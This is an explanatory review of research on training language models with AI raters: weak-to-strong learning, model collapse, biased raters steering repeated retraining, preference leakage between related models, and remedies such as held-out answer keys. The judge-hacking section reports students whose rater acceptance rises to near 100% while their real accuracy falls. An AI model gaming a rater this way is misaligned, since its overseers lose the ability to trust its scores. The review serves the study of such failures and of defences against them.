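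Burns and colleagues attribute the gains to what the student already knows. A large model has learned from its pretraining text to tell whether one sentence follows from another, so it only needs the labels to learn which question to answer. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment with open models, explains that the student could learn to predict either the true answer or the small rater's answer. Predicting the rater's answer fits the training labels better, but predicting the true answer fits them fairly well and is much easier for a large model to learn, so it learns that first. With longer training, it can also begin to learn the rater's mistakes, and in some of the original experiments its accuracy on the true labels eventually fell.

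This fits the experiments on abstention. A student tends to learn what it can easily recognise in a question, whether that is the truth or a crude category such as "former state". Errors that follow no such pattern are hard to learn except by memorising each one.

Burns and colleagues acknowledge two reasons why the result may not apply to future models. Their students' training data included a lot of text by people who could do these tasks well, so the right behaviour may have been unusually easy to bring out. That data also probably contained little that would help the students imitate a small model's errors, while a future model's data would contain plenty of human errors to imitate. The experiment also still depends on ground truth, because the weak rater learned its task from correct labels.

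In EleutherAI's version, a Qwen model with half a billion weights labeled the training data for Llama 3 8B. The student beat its rater on all 21 datasets where a difference was possible. Attempts to improve the student further mostly failed. For example, the group twice relabeled the data with the trained student and trained a fresh copy on the new labels, but saw no consistent improvement.

Preference data remains difficult. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on labels from smaller reward models, then tested them on other datasets meant to measure the same quality, such as helpfulness. Students that did well on the dataset they had trained on often did poorly on the others. They reduced the problem by keeping the student's internal activations close to those of the pretrained model, but this didn't always work. In one case the student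 was 0.33 points better than its rater on the original dataset and 2.61 points worse on another.

Their results also show that the usual measure means little when the weak rater and the ceiling model are almost equally accurate, because it divides by the gap between them. One student recovered 1,537.5% of the gap on its own dataset, which was possible only because that gap was so small.

### Gains from a different set of mistakes

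Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, argue that the rater adds its own knowledge to what the labels bring out of the student, and that it adds more when its mistakes differ from the student's. If the labels instead only bring out what the student knows, any reasonably accurate rater should work.

To test this they needed a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy, because two very accurate models will agree on most questions even if their errors are unrelated. Their measure takes the agreement between two models, subtracts the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy, and divides by the most that could remain:

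similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose two models are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, they will both be right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%, so they will agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 84%, their similarity is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. The full measure uses the probabilities the models give to each option and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

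The researchers repeated the weak-to-strong experiment with 12 pairs of open models on 15 tasks. Students gained more on tasks where they differed more from their rater, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. The correlation shrank to −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy between rater and student, so much, but not all, of the pattern reflects how much better the rater was at the start.

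These were the average accuracies:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Weak rater | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the weak rater's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |
| Either the weak rater or the student trained on correct labels is right | 89.2% |

The student surpassed its rater by 3.3 points, a little under half the gap between the rater and the student trained on correct labels. The last row is higher still because the weak rater was right about some questions that the student trained on correct labels got wrong.

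Goel and colleagues found that the student trained on the rater's labels was 71.9% accurate on questions that the rater got wrong but a student trained on correct labels got right. It can't have learned those answers by copying the rater, so this supports the idea that labels bring out existing knowledge. Its accuracy was 42.2% on questions that the rater got right but the other student got wrong, which they attribute entirely to knowledge passed on by the rater.

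That second inference is too strong. Each task has two possible answers, so a student guessing would be right about half the time. Two training runs of the same model can also give different answers to hard questions by chance. Some of the 42.2% may come from the rater, but we can't tell how much from that figure alone.

### Raters that make the same mistakes

If a student benefits from a rater that makes different mistakes, it should learn less from one whose mistakes resemble its own. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the more accurate models were, the more alike their mistakes were, even between models from different developers. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, so the trend may have changed. If it continues, a student will have less to learn from another developer's model.

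Similarity also affects the scores directly. When nine AI raters marked answers from a range of models without reference answers, all nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged the small Qwen2.5-7B to be right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67% of the time, although Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, by 51% to 41%. Choosing a rater from a different company therefore doesn't guarantee an independent rating.

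Yue and Vance's experiments with newer raters show how errors that raters share can make a student lose knowledge. When one of four strict AI raters rejected a correct PopQA answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. The researchers also tried a panel of five raters that accepted an answer only if most of them did. At the same strictness, the panel rejected 10 or 11 of the twelve correct training answers about former states, and its students lost 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the capitals they had known. A majority vote removes errors that raters make separately, but it could not remove this one because the raters shared it.

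### What survives of the copying objection

A student can surpass its rater, contrary to the objection, because it also brings its own answers and knowledge to training. GPT-4o's ratings could improve a student that solved more integration problems than GPT-4o did, and GPT-4 could learn a task from GPT-2-level labels and still perform above that level.

A narrower version of this limit holds for facts. A score can't supply a right answer that the student never writes, and a rater that can't recognise the right answer will favour it only by luck. When a model rates itself, the rater and student start with the same knowledge, so the rater has nothing extra to pass on. The limit is weaker in mathematics, where a better method can find the answer.

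The objection also implies that a student will learn its rater's errors, but it learns only some of them. An error about one answer mostly affects only that question, while an error that follows a pattern the student can recognise spreads to new questions, and the student may take it further than the rater did. A rater's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the harm its errors will do. If a rater wrongly rejects 12 correct answers scattered over 750 questions, the student may lose almost nothing, but if all 12 are about former states, the student can stop naming their capitals altogether.

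## What happens when the rater errs and the loop repeats?

A rater's mistakes matter more when training repeats, because the model trained in one round writes the answers for the next. A model that trains repeatedly on its own unrated output gradually loses information. A rater can prevent that loss and improve the model, but over many rounds the model moves towards whatever the rater accepts, including wrong answers.

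### Retraining without a rater

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied successive models, each trained on text generated by the one before. In what they call model collapse, the models first lose rare content and later converge on a narrow range of outputs that look little like the original data.

The main cause is that a finite dataset can miss rare content. If a phrase has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in any one sample, a dataset of 1,000 samples will miss it about 37% of the time.

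The researchers tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. By the fifth generation, the model answered a prompt about medieval church towers with text about translation into more than 100 languages. But when they kept a random 10% of the original text in each generation's training data, performance declined only slightly.

In much of this early work, each new dataset replaced the old one. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that developers are more likely to add new data to the old. They trained small language models on short stories. When each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, the error on test stories kept rising. When they added the new stories to all the earlier ones, including the originals, the error stayed level or fell.

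In a simple linear model, replacing the old data with each new batch provably makes the squared error grow in proportion to the number of generations, while accumulating the data keeps the error below a fixed limit. With accumulation, the newest batch in generation *i* makes up only 1/*i* of the data, so the squared error it adds shrinks in proportion to 1/*i*². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65 no matter how many generations are added. Accumulation protected a face-generating model less well. Its error still rose slowly, and its pictures lost details such as glasses.

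Whether accumulation prevents collapse depends partly on how collapse is defined. For Gerstgrasser and colleagues, preventing collapse means that the error doesn't grow without limit, but a model that meets this standard can still be worse than one trained only on real data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes this outcome when too much synthetic data accumulates. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work in which collapse persists in mixed data, and an argument that accumulation only delays it. According to research cited in *Position* (2026), about 1% synthetic data can change how large models improve with scale. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable when no real data enters training.

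An average score can hide some of the damage. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), accumulated synthetic data strengthened the maths skills that Llama-3-8B-Instruct was already good at and weakened those it was poor at.

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats repeated retraining as a random walk of the model's parameters. Adding a rater biases the walk in a particular direction.

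### A rater with a slightly wrong belief

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, work out where a rater leads in linear regression, where the model predicts a number *y* from inputs *x*:

*y* = *x* · θ_true + noise.

The developer wants to estimate the coefficients θ_true. The rater has its own belief about them, θ_rater, and accepts a data point if

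|*y* − *x* · θ_rater| ≤ *r*‖*x*‖ + *s*,

where ‖*x*‖ is the length of *x* and *s* is an allowance for noise. In other words, the rater accepts a value that is close enough to its own prediction. A smaller *r* makes it stricter. The distance between θ_rater and θ_true is its bias. The developer sees only whether the rater accepts each point.

The developer fits the first model to real data. In each round, the model generates new values, the rater discards some, and the developer fits the next model only to those that remain.

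Filtering reduces random error but can introduce bias. The trade is easiest to follow for a single quantity, such as the length of a table. Let σ² be the variance of one measurement. The average of *n*₀ real measurements has an expected squared error of σ²/*n*₀. After one round with *n*₁ accepted values, it is approximately

σ² × [ *m*₂/*n*₁ + *m*₁² + (*m*₂² + *m*₁*m*₃)/*n*₀ ].

The three constants describe a bell curve centred on the true length, with everything the rater would reject cut off. *m*₁ is how far the cut shifts the average, *m*₂ is the share of the variance that remains, and *m*₃ measures how lopsided the remaining curve is. If the rater's belief is correct, *m*₁ and *m*₃ are zero, and because *m*₂ is always below 1, the error falls as long as there is enough generated data.

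Suppose the developer starts with 100 real measurements and the rater accepts every value within one standard deviation, σ, of its belief. The squared error starts at 0.01σ². With unlimited generated data, one round has these results:

- If the rater's belief is correct, the error falls to about 0.0008σ².
- If the belief is off by 0.1σ, the error falls to about 0.006σ².
- If the belief is off by 0.2σ, the error rises to about 0.021σ².

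A better starting model needs a more accurate rater. With 10,000 real measurements, the squared error starts at 0.0001σ². A rater whose belief is off by 0.1σ makes that error about 50 times larger.

For repeated rounds, Yi and colleagues prove a limit on how far the model is from the rater's belief. If *D_k* is the expected squared distance after *k* rounds, then

*D_k* ≤ ρ^(2*k*) × *D*₀ + *p*σ² × (sum of ρ^(2(*k*−*j*)−1) / *n_j* over *j* from 0 to *k* − 1).

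Here *p* is the number of coefficients, *n_j* is the number of accepted values per coefficient in round *j*, and ρ is a constant between 0 and 1. The first term shrinks with every round. The second comes from random noise and disappears if the developer keeps increasing the amount of accepted data. The model therefore converges to θ_rater, whatever the true coefficients are. A stricter rater makes it converge faster, but to the same point.

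An invented example shows how this can first help and then hurt. The true value is 10, the rater's belief is 9 and the model starts at 14. Each round moves the model halfway to the rater's belief:

| Round | Model's value | Distance from the rater's belief | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 14 | 5 | 4 |
| 1 | 11.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 10.25 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 9.63 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
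| 4 | 9.31 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 9.16 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| After many rounds | 9 | 0 | 1 |

The error falls from 4 to 0.25 in two rounds, then climbs towards 1. The rater judges every round an improvement, so its verdicts can't be used to decide when to stop. This model still ends closer to the truth than it began, but one that started at 10.5 would end further away. The error falls and then rises only if the truth lies between the starting model and the rater. If the model started at 6, its error would fall steadily from 4 towards 1.

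A rater that sets a limit on only one side is worse. Yi and colleagues prove that if the rater rejects values that are too high but none that are too low, the estimate eventually falls below any given number. A rater that rejects short answers but never long ones might similarly push a language model toward longer and longer answers, although the proof covers only the estimate of a single number.

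In linear regression, every verdict affects the same few coefficients, so small shifts in the same direction add up. Verdicts on separate facts, as in Yue and Vance's experiment, have much less in common.

### Digits and news summaries

Yi and colleagues tested the theory on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained an image generator on only 500 real images. The rater was a separate network that estimated how likely an image was to be real, and the strongest version had trained on 60,000 real images. In each of 40 rounds, the generator produced new images, and the researchers retrained it on the 10% that the rater scored highest for each digit.

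The measure of image quality was Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares statistics of generated and real images, with lower scores being better. With the strongest rater, FID improved quickly and then levelled off, reaching 21.17 at best. A generator trained on all 60,000 real images scored 17.56. Without filtering, the images became much worse, and weaker raters gave smaller gains or a decline.

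The rater had far more information about real digits than the generator did, so this was an open loop. When the generator also started with all 60,000 images, filtering still prevented collapse but no longer improved FID.

The loss, a second measure that reflects how well the model accounts for real test images, fell for the first 10 to 15 of 50 rounds and then rose. It ended near 111, compared with 92 for the generator trained on all the real images. Adding 5,000, 30,000 or 50,000 generated images per round changed how fast the loss moved but barely affected where it ended, as the theory predicts. FID kept improving while the loss rose, so a developer who tracked only FID would have missed the reversal.

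In a language test, SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, summarised news articles over 15 rounds. The researchers kept the 12.5% of summaries that scored highest on ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with human-written reference summaries. The model's test scores rose and then levelled off, while without filtering they stayed near their starting value. Because the filter relied on reference summaries and not an AI rater, this experiment supports the early gain from filtering but does not test the effect of a mistaken rater.

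### Higher acceptance without higher accuracy

In these experiments the developer filtered the data. Reinforcement learning instead rewards every answer the rater accepts, including wrong ones. When the rater's score rises without a matching rise in real quality, researchers call it reward hacking.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured this on school maths problems. The students were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. The raters were frozen language models that saw the problem and the student's solution but no reference answer. Every few training steps, Wang used an answer key to check the student's most probable answers to 200 held-out problems. These are the results after 150 steps with three raters from the Qwen2.5 family:

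| Student | Rater | Answers accepted | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 0.5B | 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 0.5B | 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| 1.5B | 1.5B | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| 1.5B | 3B | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| 1.5B | 7B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

Wang tested 12 combinations of student and rater. Acceptance rose in all 11 where Wang recorded it. Average accuracy never rose more than 3.7 points above its starting value at any check, which is about one standard error for 200 problems.

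Wang then repeated the training with the answer key as the rater. On 500 held-out problems, the larger student gained 5.4 points, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 9.6, so the AI raters' verdicts seem to explain why this student had failed to improve. The smaller student gained only 2.2 points with the answer key, which could be chance. The most striking case, in which acceptance rose from 57% to 91%, therefore doesn't show that the rater kept the smaller student from improving.

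Accuracy during training could also mislead a developer. After 50 steps with the 3B rater, the larger student's accuracy had risen 23 points on randomly sampled answers, with no detectable gain on its most probable answers. The student had mostly become more consistent, as in sharpening. Training with the answer key had the same effect at this stage.

The experiment covers one kind of problem, with two to four runs per combination and no penalty for moving far from the starting model. The raters had at most 8 billion weights and gave verdicts without writing out any reasoning. The experiment doesn't show that every AI rater fails this way, and Simonds and colleagues reported a real gain from GPT-4o's verdicts on integration problems. Wang designed and checked the study, and an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, ran the computations and wrote the manuscript.

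### Raters related to the generator

A developer might try to catch such failures by having an AI rater evaluate the finished student. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that this evaluation can be biased if the rater is related to the model that wrote the student's training data.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each wrote answers to 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate copy of each student model on each set of answers, then had the same three models compare the students' answers in pairs. For each student, they averaged its win rates under two raters, its teacher (the model that wrote its training answers) and another model, and measured how far the win rate under the teacher exceeded that average. If a student wins 60% of comparisons under its teacher and 40% under the other rater, the average is 50%, and 60% is 20% higher than that. The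 leakage score averages this excess over the two students in a pair.

For Mistral-7B students taught by GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6%. It was close to zero for the pair taught by GPT-4o and Llama, so the bias isn't universal. With the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, the researchers also varied how the rater was related to the model that wrote the training data:

| Relationship | Leakage score |
|---|---|
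| Same model | 23.6% |
| One model trained on the other's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The score was much lower, at 5.2%, when the related model only chose between pairs of answers for the student to train on. A model therefore seems to pass on less of its style by rating answers than by writing them. Leakage was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics.

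The raters mostly failed to identify their own students' answers, so asking them to do so is a poor test for this bias. A small classifier trained to identify the student was right 82.4% of the time. After another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score in one comparison fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | Main cost | What it can catch | What it can miss |
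|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out answer key | Obtaining correct answers | Falling accuracy behind a rising score | Quality that no key can define |
| Fresh human labels on a sample | One to ten dollars or more per judgement | Mistakes the rater shares with the generator | Errors people overlook, rare kinds of question |
| Automatic checker | Building it and defining the task exactly | Answers that fail the check | Mistakes in the definition |
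| Stronger rater | More computation per verdict | Errors a weaker rater accepts | Its own remaining bias |
| More varied raters | Several verdicts per answer | Errors that raters make separately | Errors they share |

A held-out answer key has the best evidence behind it. In Wang's experiment, the raters' acceptance rates looked like success in every row of the table, and only checking against the key showed that accuracy was flat or falling. A developer can stop training when accuracy stops improving, as Shafayat and colleagues did using about 170 known answers.

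The key needs enough problems to detect small changes. With 200 problems, the standard error is about 3.4 points, so a fall from 33% to 9% would be detectable but one from 61% to 59% would not. Reducing the standard error to one point takes about 2,400 problems. The program that applies the key also makes mistakes. Wang checked 300 answers that a rater had accepted and the program had marked wrong, and found that the program had misread 5.7% of them.

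Where there is no answer key, people can label a sample of answers. At Lambert's prices, 2,400 judgements would cost at least $2,400 to $24,000. The labels need to cover the student's latest answers, because training changes which mistakes the rater sees. In Wang's experiment, the 3B rater accepted 27% of the smaller student's wrong answers before training and 86% late in training, although the rater hadn't changed. A random sample may also contain too few questions of a rare kind. In Yue and Vance's experiment, 17 of the 750 training questions were about former states, so a random sample of 200 would include only about four or five of them.

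Human labels can help correct a rater as well as test it. *Preference Leakage* uses comparisons labelled by people to measure how much more often GPT-4's errors favoured a related student model than the other model. Adjusting the scores with a held-out set reduced this difference from 17.8 to 7.3 points, but changing the prompt did not reduce it (18.3 points).

Correct data can also change where the loop ends. In the toy case, suppose the developer still moves the model halfway to the rater's belief, then mixes in correct data as a fifth of each round. The model would settle at about 9.33 instead of 9, which is closer to the truth but still wrong.

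An automatic checker removes the AI rater's judgement from the loop, but someone has to build it. *CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) builds one for questions about cause and effect, such as how large a tumour would have been if the patient had received a drug. A language model writes a program that simulates the system, and running the program gives the answer. The difficult step is translating existing knowledge into code. Working step by step, Qwen2.5-7B produced a correct simulator in 52 of 100 attempts for a stroke scale and 84 of 100 for a simple medical network. An incorrect simulator would still give definite answers, and the student model would learn from them.

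Stronger raters reduce the harm but don't remove it. Late in Wang's training runs with the smaller student, the three Qwen2.5 raters accepted 99%, 86% and 47% of wrong answers, from smallest to largest. Size doesn't reliably predict this rate across model families, since a Llama rater with 8 billion weights accepted 76% and an OLMo-2 rater with 7 billion accepted 89%.

Chojecki (2025), in *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play*, argues that when training stalls, developers should strengthen the verifier rather than the generator, for instance by combining several raters or using a program as the verifier. The argument is purely theoretical. Combining raters helps only if their errors differ. In the toy case, five raters with beliefs of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 average to the true value of 10, but five with beliefs of 9 still average to 9. The panel in Yue and Vance's experiment likewise kept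 the errors its raters shared.
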